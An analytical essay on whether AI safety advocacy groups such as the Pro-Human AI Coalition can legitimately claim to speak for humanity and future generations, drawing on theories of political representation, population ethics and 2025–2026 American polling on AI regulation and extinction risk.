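# AI safety advocates' claims to speak for humanity and future generations

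## What it means to speak for humanity in AI policy

Some organisations that campaign on the risks of artificial intelligence say they speak for humanity, or for people not yet born. They make this claim to governments drafting AI rules, to international bodies and to the public. How much attention officials owe them depends partly on whether the claim holds, and judging that requires first settling what the claim means.

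A recent example comes from the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations from technology, policy, research and philanthropy. Project Liberty announced the alliance on 15 September 2026 in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition's website has the words "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." across the top.

Read beside the sentence on lobbyists, the sentence on humanity suggests that the coalition works for humanity as a lobbyist works for a company. A company hires a lobbyist, decides what the lobbyist should ask for, and can end the contract. If humanity "has" a coalition in that sense, people have engaged it and can dismiss it. The coalition's founders describe a different origin. They write that no single organisation could redirect the course of AI, so "We built a Coalition that can." Its members are research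 centres, foundations, think tanks and advocacy groups on four continents. On a weaker reading, humanity has a coalition in the sense that somebody is on its side. This requires no one's permission, but it gives up most of the likeness to lobbyists. Slogans are meant to be memorable, and it would be unfair to read this one like a contract, but the same ambiguity appears in more sober wording.

Anthony Aguirre co-founded both the coalition and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank dating from 2014. The institute became widely known in 2023 for an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their most advanced training for at least six months, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a press release of 4 March 2026, quotes Aguirre on a "movement of ordinary Americans who are fighting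 for a human future". It also quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies promising a brighter future for "our families and every generation to come", so people other than AI specialists also invoke future generations. Two campaign groups, ControlAI and PauseAI, and a legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the release announced. By doing so, they supported a text about what humanity should keep, which is a much weaker claim than claiming to represent humanity.

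Many of these groups worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They fear, for instance, that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Some of their supporters are also longtermists. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority and, in its strong form, the most important one. Its defenders argue that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than live now, and that what happens to them matters. A person can fear extinction without being a longtermist, because extinction would also kill people who are alive today.

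### Four things an advocate may mean

Advocates who say they speak for humanity may mean that they represent humanity, act for its good, know something that bears on its good, or are among those affected. Each of these claims needs a different kind of support.

"We represent these people" is a representative claim in the full sense, a statement that one person or body speaks or acts for others, who may accept or reject the claim. An advocate can support it only by showing that those people voted, joined or signed, or that they accepted the advocate and kept some way of objecting. The campaign group Ekō tries to gather this support through *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a page where it collects signatures for the declaration and tells visitors that their names will give lawmakers "a political mandate". Signing does give permission, but only on behalf of the signer.

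Advocates can truthfully say "we act for their good" without a mandate from the people they mean. A small child's guardian needs no mandate from the child, but she does need a defensible view of what is good for the child, and other people need some reason to trust that she puts that good ahead of her own advantage. Toscano's remark about generations to come is a claim of this kind. In *The Concept of Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967) found the same idea in the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, for whom interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". If she reads him correctly, somebody can represent an interest without consulting anyone whose interest it is, so the idea suits people who cannot answer. But it is hard to say what the interest is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, researchers still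 lack an agreed account of objective interests that they can apply, and many political scientists have fallen back on the preferences that people express. Even two people who agree that humanity should survive may disagree completely about whether to slow AI down.

Advocates can claim "we know something that bears on their good" without having constituents. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam may warn the people in the valley without asking their permission, and they would be sensible to have the dam inspected. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers signed it, and they offered their knowledge of the technology. Evidence that others can examine supports this kind of claim, as does a record of having been right before. But the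 engineer's knowledge of the crack gives her only one voice among many in deciding whether the valley should pay for repairs or move away.

Advocates who say "we are among those affected" need to show that they are exposed to the harm. Ekō makes this claim when it writes that AI companies treat the world as a laboratory and that "we are their test subjects". Exposure is easy to show when a danger threatens everyone alive, but it doesn't set advocates apart, since the head of an AI company and her lobbyists would die in the same catastrophe. With local harms, people can show an exposure that most of their fellow citizens lack, as those who live beside a data centre can. The AI Now Institute published statements supporting a People's AI Action Plan, whose backers want American AI to deliver first for "the American people". In one of them, the director of Memphis Community Against Pollution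 objected to the environmental damage from data centres. Nobody alive today can claim to be affected as a member of a future generation.

In practice, advocates combine these meanings. Within a few lines, the Pro-Human AI Coalition counts its members among the affected by writing of "our memories and data", claims knowledge by predicting that today's decisions will have an impact for generations, and claims to act for people's good by promising better outcomes for humankind. Its slogan adds a claim to represent people, which would remain unsupported even if everything else on the page were proved.

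### Delegates and trustees

Theorists developed their ideas of representation mostly by studying people whose position nobody doubts, such as members of parliaments. Pitkin's plainest definition of representing is to "make present again", meaning that absent people still count because someone present speaks or acts for them. People have long disagreed about whether a representative should be a delegate, who carries out the instructions of the people represented, or a trustee, who acts on their own judgement of what is good for those people.

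The best-known defence of the trustee dates from 3 November 1774, just after the voters of Bristol had elected Burke to the British Parliament. A colleague had told them that his own will ought to be subservient to theirs. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke answered that he owed them his judgement as well as his industry, and that he would betray them if he sacrificed that judgement to their opinion. He argued partly on practical grounds that members of Parliament hear the arguments before they decide, whereas voters who send binding orders from three hundred miles away decide before the discussion begins. He also held that Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, so a member had to resist even his own city if its wishes went against the good of the nation.

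Advocates for humanity are closer to Burke's trustee than to a delegate, because eight billion people have issued no common instruction and unborn people cannot issue one. Like Burke, they appeal to a single interest of the whole. But Burke was elected, and his voters could remove him. According to the editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he acted on his principle, on Irish trade among other issues, and caused so much discontent that he plainly could not win in 1780. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which he kept until he retired in 1794. An organisation that lives on donations may likewise be able to continue without the support of the people it claims to represent.

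Pitkin argued that a representative acts in people's interest and in a way that is responsive to them, and that their wishes must at least be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Living people meet that condition even when nobody has consulted them. Unborn people have no wishes yet, and it is doubtful whether a representative can be responsive to wishes that may never exist.

### Representatives whom nobody elected

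Unlike Burke, most AI advocates hold no office. The political theorist Michael Saward, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept or reject. The claim has five parts: a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent. In the coalition's slogan, the maker is whoever wrote it, the subject is the coalition, and the audience is the public and its officials. The object is humanity as the slogan pictures it, a single party facing a few corporations. The referent is the world's actual population, which includes those corporations' employees, their satisfied customers and people who want the technology sooner. Someone who rejects the slogan may be rejecting the coalition as a representative or the slogan's picture of humanity.

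Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024), a philosophical study of unelected spokespeople, gives the audience an even larger role. Salkin defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others, although no election or regular procedure selected that person. If a woman complains to the council on her own account and the councillors treat the complaint as her street's, she becomes the street's representative, even if neither she nor her neighbours know it. Audiences can give someone this role by attributing her words to the group, by relying on her for information about what its members want, or by inviting her to stand in for them. Officials who invited an AI safety group to a meeting as the voice of humanity would make it humanity's informal representative in this sense. Salkin distinguishes this from authorisation, since the speaker's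 influence comes from the audience and not from the group.

Salkin thinks the practice is valuable, especially for people whom elected politicians ignore, because it can bring neglected interests before lawmakers. She also sees dangers in it: "One cannot, after all, impeach the unelected." One of her cases is Booker T. Washington, who spoke in the name of all Black Americans in Atlanta in 1895 when he made concessions to white southerners and pledged them the "patient, sympathetic help of my race". W. E. B. Du Bois persistently criticized how Washington represented Black Americans. He could do so because he was alive, belonged to the group and had readers, whereas no member of a future generation can contradict an advocate in that way.

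### Authorisation, accountability and presence

Theorists commonly assess a representative's claim to speak for others by authorisation, accountability and presence. In *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world*, the philosopher O'Neill (2001) asked what basis remains for representing those who can provide none of these.

Authorisation is the act by which people give someone permission to speak for them. Election is the most familiar form, though some theorists prefer a lottery. Joining an organisation with a declared purpose is a weaker form that covers only those who join. Authorisation determines whether a representative holds the position legitimately, but a legitimate representative may still do the job badly.

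Accountability is the duty to answer to those represented, who can correct or remove the representative. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of the word: explaining what one did and why, and facing a penalty for doing it badly. Any campaign group can explain itself in public, but penalties are harder to arrange. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who studied international organisations, listed seven ways of holding them to account, including courts, funders, markets, peers and public reputation. Several of these could constrain a campaigning charity, but they mostly give power to people other than those represented. Most of humanity cannot penalise a group that claims to speak for it, as a funder can by withdrawing its money.

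Presence means being a member of the group one represents. People who share a group's circumstances may understand it better and win its trust sooner, but Pitkin objected that likeness by itself leaves no room for accountability. Iris Marion Young pointed out that no member resembles all the others, so a Latino representative may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. The difficulty grows with the size of the group, and the staff of a think tank are a tiny and unusual sample of humanity.

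An advocate for living people can therefore partly pass each test, and can improve by recruiting members, holding votes or opening its decisions to challenge. An advocate for unborn people fails all three tests, because unborn people cannot appoint or dismiss anyone and are not present. Governments and companies that invoke future generations fail in the same way as AI safety groups.

### Being heard and being given weight

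An advocate who fails these tests can still be heard in a decision. Standing entitles a speaker to be heard, or to be given weight, in a decision (in court, it is the right to bring a case), and a speaker may be entitled to a hearing but not to extra weight. Burke made this distinction in passing. He told voters in Bristol, "To deliver an opinion, is the right of all men", but he gave constituents' opinion more weight because of who they are, calling it "weighty and respectable" and something a representative must always consider most seriously.

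In a policy consultation, a government or international body publishes a proposal or a list of questions, invites comments by a deadline, and considers them before it decides. It may also hold hearings or invite selected groups to meetings. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi distinguishes between attendance, voice and voting. In her terms, a consultation offers some attendance and voice but no vote.

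Hearing one more comment in an open consultation takes little effort, so a retired teacher and the Pro-Human AI Coalition may both comment without anyone having elected them. Asking for extra weight is different, because seats and attention are limited and one speaker's gain can be another's loss. An official gives a submission extra weight when she counts it as the voice of many, reserves its author a seat on an advisory body, or takes the author's word for what people want and stops asking them. Salkin cites a complaint the journalist George Monbiot heard from activists that world leaders saw the singer Bono as the representative of the poor and so did not invite the poor. Similarly, a government that accepted one coalition as humanity's voice could come to believe that it had already heard from humanity.

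Giving weight to a speaker is also different from giving weight to what the speaker has shown. A sound argument about AI risk deserves the same consideration from a student as from an alliance of 50 organisations, and a claim to represent humanity does not strengthen it. An advocate with relevant knowledge can ask officials to give weight to the evidence, as far as others can confirm it. People exposed to a harm deserve a hearing, and they deserve extra weight if they are more exposed than others. An advocate who wants extra weight for representing living people has to show that those people have given permission and can hold the advocate to account. An advocate who claims to act for the good of people who cannot speak has to argue that such people should have trustees and that the advocate is fit to be one.

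## Living people, unborn people and humanity as a whole

When advocates say "humanity", they may mean the people alive now, the people who may live later, or the human species as a single thing with a history and perhaps a future. These constituencies (the groups a representative speaks for) differ enormously in size, and only living people can respond to what is said on their behalf. An advocate who shifts between them can end up claiming to speak for the large number of people who may live later while also claiming the consent of people alive now.

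### Living people

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and nearly all of them have a survival interest, meaning an interest in humanity escaping destruction. For most, this includes the ordinary wish not to die early or lose their children. Many of the disasters that AI safety groups fear would come soon. If one came in 2040, most of its victims would be people alive today.

People who share this interest can still disagree about what to do. A woman of 70 with an incurable disease may accept more risk than her healthy grandson would, if faster AI research might find her a cure. People also differ over what they would give up for safety. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's question of whether states would have to watch everybody all the time if anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction in a garden shed. Someone may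 badly want humanity to survive and still refuse to live under such surveillance. Officials can ask living people which risks and restrictions they would accept, and those people may object if an advocate gets their answer wrong.

### Unborn people and the choice of who will exist

Nobody can ask unborn people anything, and today's decisions also affect which of them will ever exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored the implications in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a few months later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Any policy that changes whom people meet or when they have children therefore changes who will be alive later.

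Suppose a government must decide whether AI developers need a licence before they train their most powerful models. With licensing, firms hire different people, data centres go up in different towns, and some office workers keep jobs they would otherwise have lost. Some couples meet who would never have met without it, and others conceive their children in a different month. These differences spread, and probably nobody alive in 2200 would have existed if the government had chosen differently.

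Now suppose that the government decides against licensing and that, as a result, a few companies watch everyone in 2200 and people have little say in how they live, though they still find life worth living. A woman alive then complains that the government should have required licences. But if it had, she would never have existed, so the decision has not made her worse off. The same is true of everyone around her. This is the non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* also describes for environmental policy, where the responsible choice very probably benefits no particular future person and instead brings a different and better-off set of people into existence.

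The problem depends on the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Parfit's phrase for this idea, that a bad act must be "bad for" someone. If that is right, the woman has no complaint against the government, and an advocate who had opposed its decision in her name could not have been voicing a complaint of hers.

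According to Schmidt and Barrett, many political philosophers believe we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence below some minimum standard of living, or in conditions that will violate their rights. On that view, the woman can object to the surveillance even though she had no better life available. Other philosophers suggest that we owe duties to future people under a description, such as "the citizens of 2200, whoever they turn out to be". An airline, for example, has a duty to provide safe aircraft for next year's passengers before any of them has bought a ticket, regardless of who eventually buys one. This fits political representation quite well, since a member of parliament also represents people who move to the district after the election. The approach works as long as somebody will eventually fit the description.

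### Extinction and people who never exist

If humanity dies out before 2200, there will be no citizens of 2200. Schmidt and Barrett ask, "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?" The people killed in the catastrophe would certainly be victims, but an advocate for unborn people claims to speak for others too. If she fails to prevent extinction, the unborn people she speaks for never exist and so never lose anything. If she succeeds, they may be glad to be alive, but nobody has wronged them by letting humanity die out.

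An advocate who opposes extinction in the name of people who would otherwise never exist is making a different kind of claim from a lawyer who manages a trust for a family's future grandchildren. The lawyer also acts for people who may never exist, and nobody finds this strange, but her job is to make sure that any grandchildren who are born get their money. If none are born, the money goes to someone else, and it would be odd to say that the grandchildren had lost it. It would be odder still if the lawyer told the family to have children because her clients wanted to exist, and the advocate's claim is more like that.

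The absence of future people may still matter. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) describes the most common argument for making the prevention of extinction a global priority: extinction would stop a vast number of people from coming into existence and living good, happy lives. The paper quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who called the end of humanity "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Someone who accepts this argument can think that extinction would be an immense loss and also admit that it would wrong no unborn person. Philosophers distinguish duties owed to particular people from a general duty to do good, and the argument needs only the general duty. It gives an advocate a reason to work to prevent extinction, but it doesn't make her a representative of unborn people.

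Other philosophers deny that there is any such loss. Jan Narveson favoured making people happy but was neutral about creating happy people. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) defends a qualified version of this view, on which extinction in itself, other things equal, makes the world neither better nor worse. On Roberts's view, we should do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist, and a violent extinction would still be terrible because of the people it killed. David Benatar goes further and argues that it would be better if no more people came into existence.

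Neutrality also has awkward consequences. The philosopher John Broome objected that it is "greedy". Suppose a policy harms some living people and also leads to a billion extra happy ones. If adding those people is neutral, the harm should still make the policy worse than doing nothing. Broome argued that the neutral addition can instead swallow up the harm, so that we can no longer call the policy worse. The essay *Puzzles for Everyone*, a reply to one critic of longtermism, points out that every position in population ethics has some unwelcome implication, so finding one is not enough to refute a view. Officials cannot expect philosophers to settle the question soon.

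Advocates' claims to speak for future generations are easier to defend when they warn of lasting tyranny than when they warn of extinction, because people would live under the tyranny and could have a complaint about it. Some longtermists fear that a dictator could use AI surveillance to hold power for centuries, or that a very powerful AI system could permanently impose whatever goals it started with. However, campaigners on AI risk often put the danger of extinction first.

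### Humanity as a whole

Even people who think that creating extra lives is neither good nor bad may feel that extinction would destroy something besides the people it killed. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity survives. The difference is that others will outlive them, which raises the question of why that should matter so much.

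Scheffler's lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which he later developed into the book *Death and the Afterlife*, start from what living people care about. By "afterlife" he means that other people go on living after we die. He asks his listeners to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Their own lives would be no shorter, yet he expects that most would be deeply dismayed and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, may happily work towards a cure that she won't live to see, but she would have much less reason to continue if there would soon be no patients.

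The asteroid would also kill people's friends and children, which could explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody in that world has to die early, but humanity will end with the last generation. He finds it plausible that such a world would suffer from "apathy, anomie, and despair". By contrast, everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

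This is a conjecture, and Scheffler admits that nobody can verify how people would react. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023), a reply in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, notes that our behaviour suggests we care rather little about future generations, and argues that his reasons do not establish his conclusion. Scheffler says that by "we" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many people that is. An advocate who relied on his argument would have to limit their claim in the same way. If he is right, the interest at stake is living people's interest in the existence of later people, so officials can ask living people about it.

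Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers an answer that depends less on anyone's feelings, namely that humanity has final value, or is valuable for its own sake. The philosopher Fanciullo explains the idea by comparing humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. A person who properly appreciates such things wants them to last. On this view, we have a reason to keep humanity going even if we have no reason to maximize the number of happy people.

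Frick can therefore care about survival and stay neutral about extra happy lives. To defend neutrality, he compares creating people with making promises. We should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make more just so that we can keep them. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that breaking a promise is bad while keeping one is neutral. If lives were like promises, even the happiest life would be no better than no life at all, and many people will find that hard to believe.

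An advocate for humanity as a whole can't assume that she also speaks for living people. If humanity is valuable in the way a cathedral is, its advocate resembles a conservator. A cathedral has no wishes and can't appoint anyone, but a conservator can still explain why it is worth saving, and other people can decide how much to spend on it. Doing this doesn't make her a spokesperson for the congregation. The survival of the species can also conflict with the interests of its members. A government could keep a dwindling population going by forcing women to have children, and those women would be right to resist.

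### How the count changes the answer

The choice of constituency matters most in practice when someone tries to calculate how much safety is worth. Suppose a measure reduces the probability of human extinction by one in a million, say from 5 per cent to 4.9999 per cent. The expected number of lives saved is the number at stake multiplied by that reduction. If only the 8.2 billion living people count, the answer is 8,200. If future people also count, and 10^16 (ten million billion) of them will live provided humanity avoids extinction, the answer is about 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive today.

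The figure of 10^16 is an assumption, but it is well within the range that longtermists discuss. According to Schmidt and Barrett, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that we should expect about 10^14 future people if humanity stays on earth. Their estimates rise to between 10^18 and 10^45 if there is even a small chance that people will settle other star systems or that future minds will be digital. Schmidt and Barrett advise readers to treat all such numbers with great caution.

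| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million cut |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | 8.2 billion | 8,200 |
| Living people and later ones, if extinction risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year | about 138 billion | about 138,000 |
| Future people, on Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate | 10^14 | 100 million |
| Future people, on the assumed figure | 10^16 | 10 billion |

A hypothetical regulator is considering a safety rule that would reduce extinction risk by one in a million but delay new medicines, causing 20,000 patients to die. If she counts only living people, she should reject the rule, because it would save 8,200 of them on average. If she also counts 10^16 future people, she should accept it, even if it caused 5 billion deaths. The evidence about the rule is the same in both cases, so anyone who persuades her to count unborn people has largely settled her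 decision. Even if she gave each future life only a millionth of the weight of a living person's, the expected benefit to future people would still equal 10,000 lives, more than the 8,200 expected among the living.

Even if future people count, someone still has to show that the rule reduces the risk. If the rule increased the risk by one in a million, the same multiplication would give an equally strong case against it. An AI company that believed its own model would make the world safer could cite the same 10^16 people to argue against delay.

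Longtermists have defended giving so much weight to these numbers with what Schmidt and Barrett call the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument. On this view, very high stakes outweigh other considerations, such as justice and political legitimacy, much as a government may override ordinary rules in a war or natural disaster. The long-term future may contain trillions of lives, so the stakes are nearly always high when institutions can affect it. Critics think this goes too far. They point to cases such as a choice between saving a hundred people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand lives in expectation, so the usual calculation favours it, but many people think it would be fanatical to let the hundred die.

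Most longtermists would not tell the regulator to accept whatever the multiplication implies. Some discount the distant future because it may never happen. Schmidt and Barrett report that the economist Tyler Cowen thinks extinction is likely enough in any given year that we should concentrate on the next few millennia and give much less weight to anyone later. Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 0.1 per cent a year and 130 million babies are born each year, roughly as many as now. Humanity can then expect to last about a thousand years and produce 130 billion more people. The expected benefit of the regulator's rule, for living and future people together, falls from 10 billion lives to about 138,000. That is 17 times the figure for living people alone, so she would still accept the rule, but she would reject it if it meant losing 200,000 lives.

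This also reveals a tension in some warnings about AI. If humanity will face high risks indefinitely, surviving this century gains it comparatively little time. Numbers like 10^16 depend on the present danger being temporary and extinction becoming very unlikely afterwards. This assumption, which Schmidt and Barrett call the "time of perils" hypothesis, is controversial.

Longtermists can also retreat from strong to weak longtermism, which treats the far future as only one key priority among several. *Puzzles for Everyone* stresses that MacAskill's own longtermism is much weaker than the view that we should maximise total happiness. A weak longtermist can tell the regulator to give the future serious weight and still let her refuse a rule that would lead to thousands of patients' deaths. This weaker view is easier to accept, but the regulator has to judge how much weight is serious, and an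 advocate can no longer defeat every objection by mentioning 10^16 people.

Advocates can avoid the dispute by counting only living people. Suppose a rich country of 100 million people is willing to spend $10 million to save one life. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would save 100 of its people in expectation, so the country should be willing to pay $1 billion for it. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that most measures against extinction risk compare well with what rich countries already spend on safety, even counting only present people. But this approach need not favour caution. Bostrom has used it to argue for developing superintelligent AI fairly soon.

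Advocates who justify their work by its value to living people can't also demand that governments put extinction far above every other catastrophe. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would kill about 8.1 billion, and one that killed everybody would kill 82 million more. If only living people count, extinction is about one per cent worse, so a government should work almost as hard to prevent the smaller disaster. If 10^16 future people also count and the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild, extinction is more than a million times worse.

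### Interests and preferences

Even if unborn people belong to the constituency, an advocate has to know something about them to speak for them. An interest is something good for a person, whether or not she knows it, while a preference is something she wants. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger can assume that the stranger has an interest in staying alive, but can't assume anything about how the stranger votes.

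We can make similar assumptions about people who will live in 2200. They will need food, clean water and protection from violence. Once they exist, they will have an interest in surviving, although philosophers disagree about whether anyone has an interest in coming into existence. They will probably also benefit from having choices. We don't know what they will value, so it is safer to leave them able to decide for themselves than to lock in our own values. Schmidt and Barrett give this as a reason for longtermists to favour free societies.

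People today disagree about whether a licensing rule would catch dangerous models, drive development abroad or protect the largest companies from competitors, and about how much delay in useful products would be acceptable. People in 2200 may know how the rule turned out, and some of them may wish their ancestors had been stricter, while others may blame them for slowing down medicine. An advocate today cannot know which group will be larger.

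Appealing to people's interest in keeping their options open helps advocates a little in choosing between policies. This interest is a reason to avoid risking extinction, which nobody can undo, and to avoid permanently banning a technology that later people might want. It is also a reason to favour laws that a later parliament can repeal. But a strict licensing law and a lenient one can both be repealed, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. An advocate of the strict law needs evidence that it would make people safer, whether or not she appeals to future generations.

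## What polls and signatures show about public support

Polls can measure support for AI policies among people alive now, but not among future generations. Pollsters ran many such surveys in 2025 and 2026, mostly in the United States, and AI safety groups published some of them themselves. These groups also collected signatures from tens of thousands of individuals and from unions, religious bodies and campaign groups.

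### Polls that campaigners published

The Future of Life Institute's main survey concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described "superhuman AI" to them and asked how, if at all, it should be developed. Some 64 per cent said that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should do so before confirming that people can control it and make it safe. This included the 30 per cent of the sample who said "never". On other questions, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe.

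The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls these preferences "a clear mandate" for policymakers and companies to be cautious. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in a press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have assumed that everyone opposed a race except the 5 per cent who wanted the technology as quickly as possible. But Bryson Gillette counted 16 per cent of respondents as content with present conditions, because they chose either the fastest option or development through normal business processes, and classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous. The survey supports Tegmark's general point, but the figure is closer to 64 per cent.

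Another poll accompanied the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. *AI Principles* (2026) reports the results from an online sample of 1,004 likely American voters, surveyed on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Respondents rated each of the declaration's principles separately. One would ban work on superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Sixty-nine per cent agreed with this principle, 9 per cent disagreed and 24 per cent were not sure (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding).

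The ban was one of the less popular principles. Some 85 per cent agreed that people should be both entitled and able to understand AI systems, steer them, set limits on them and overrule them. Strong agreement with that principle stood at 68 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the ban. Hardin's press release gave 83 per cent as the highest figure for any principle, so the campaigners slightly understated the support found in their own poll.

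### Polls by other organisations

Pollsters outside the campaign have also found that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. Most of the remaining 16 per cent were unsure. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said "too fast" in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) gives 71 per cent for an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling) gives 59 per cent for a Fox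 News poll in January.

Polls also support advocates' claim that most Americans want stricter rules for AI. When the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April whether AI should be more or less regulated, 75 per cent chose "much more" or "somewhat more" and 4 per cent chose less. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

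Answers about extinction vary much more. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. A year earlier, the figure in a YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute was 37 per cent. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

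Americans are also divided about what to do. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent did not know. The Blaze belongs to the media company of Glenn Beck, who endorsed the declaration, but these figures are less favourable to a pause than the Future of Life Institute's. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from the same week, Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". At the end of October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

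| Source | Published by campaigners? | American sample | Position or worry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Yes | 2,000 adults, Sept–Oct 2025 | Develop superhuman AI never, or only once confirmed safe | 64% |
| Bryson Gillette | Yes | The same | Pause advanced AI immediately until proven safe | 64% |
| *AI Principles* | Yes | 1,004 likely voters, Feb 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
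| Gottfried and colleagues | No | 5,119 adults, Feb 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| YouGov | No | 1,099 adult citizens, Mar–Apr 2026 | Regulate AI more | 75% |
| YouGov | No | The same | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Jain | No | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| The Blaze, on Politico's poll | No | 2,064 adults, Sept 2026 | Pause AI development | 48%, against 31% for continuing |

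### Why the answers differ

Some of the variation comes from wording. More people are "concerned" about extinction than think it "likely", which is unsurprising because people can be concerned about things they think improbable. Events matter too. Quinnipiac published its 73 per cent figure soon after current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic made headlines by warning that AI could kill everyone, whereas YouGov had asked its question in the spring.

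Part of the worry may not be specific to AI. In a different survey, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without saying which one, and 41 per cent were concerned, only slightly below the figure for AI. Some respondents may have been thinking of AI anyway, but others may have had nuclear weapons in mind or may distrust new technology in general.

Agreement bias, people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, also inflates support, particularly on subjects they have thought little about. Bryson Gillette asked respondents about several approaches to advanced AI separately, so they could support as many as they liked. About 73 per cent supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. Regulating it like software came third, ahead of the immediate pause, so at least 64 per cent must have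 supported that. The two figures add up to at least 137 per cent, so more than a third of respondents supported both, even though companies need official approval to sell a new medicine but not to sell most software.

The answers of people who work in AI overlapped in the same way. In that group, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and a larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Either side can make these people look like allies by citing only one of the answers.

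Pollsters can reduce agreement bias by making people choose between options. When Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing, 48 per cent wanted a pause, compared with the 64 per cent who had supported one in the Future of Life Institute's survey a year earlier. The wording also differed, so agreement bias may not explain the whole gap. The poll published with the declaration also offered some choices. Some 77 per cent preferred the campaigners' position that AI must stay under human control, while 11 per cent preferred a statement that AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter. Agreement bias cannot explain such a large difference.

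In the last of these choices, 80 per cent sided with the campaigners. The statement they preferred combined human control with privacy, protection for children and families, and holding companies to account, while the alternative was narrow liability and letting markets decide. A voter who cared only about her children's privacy had good reason to choose the first statement, whatever she thought of superintelligence.

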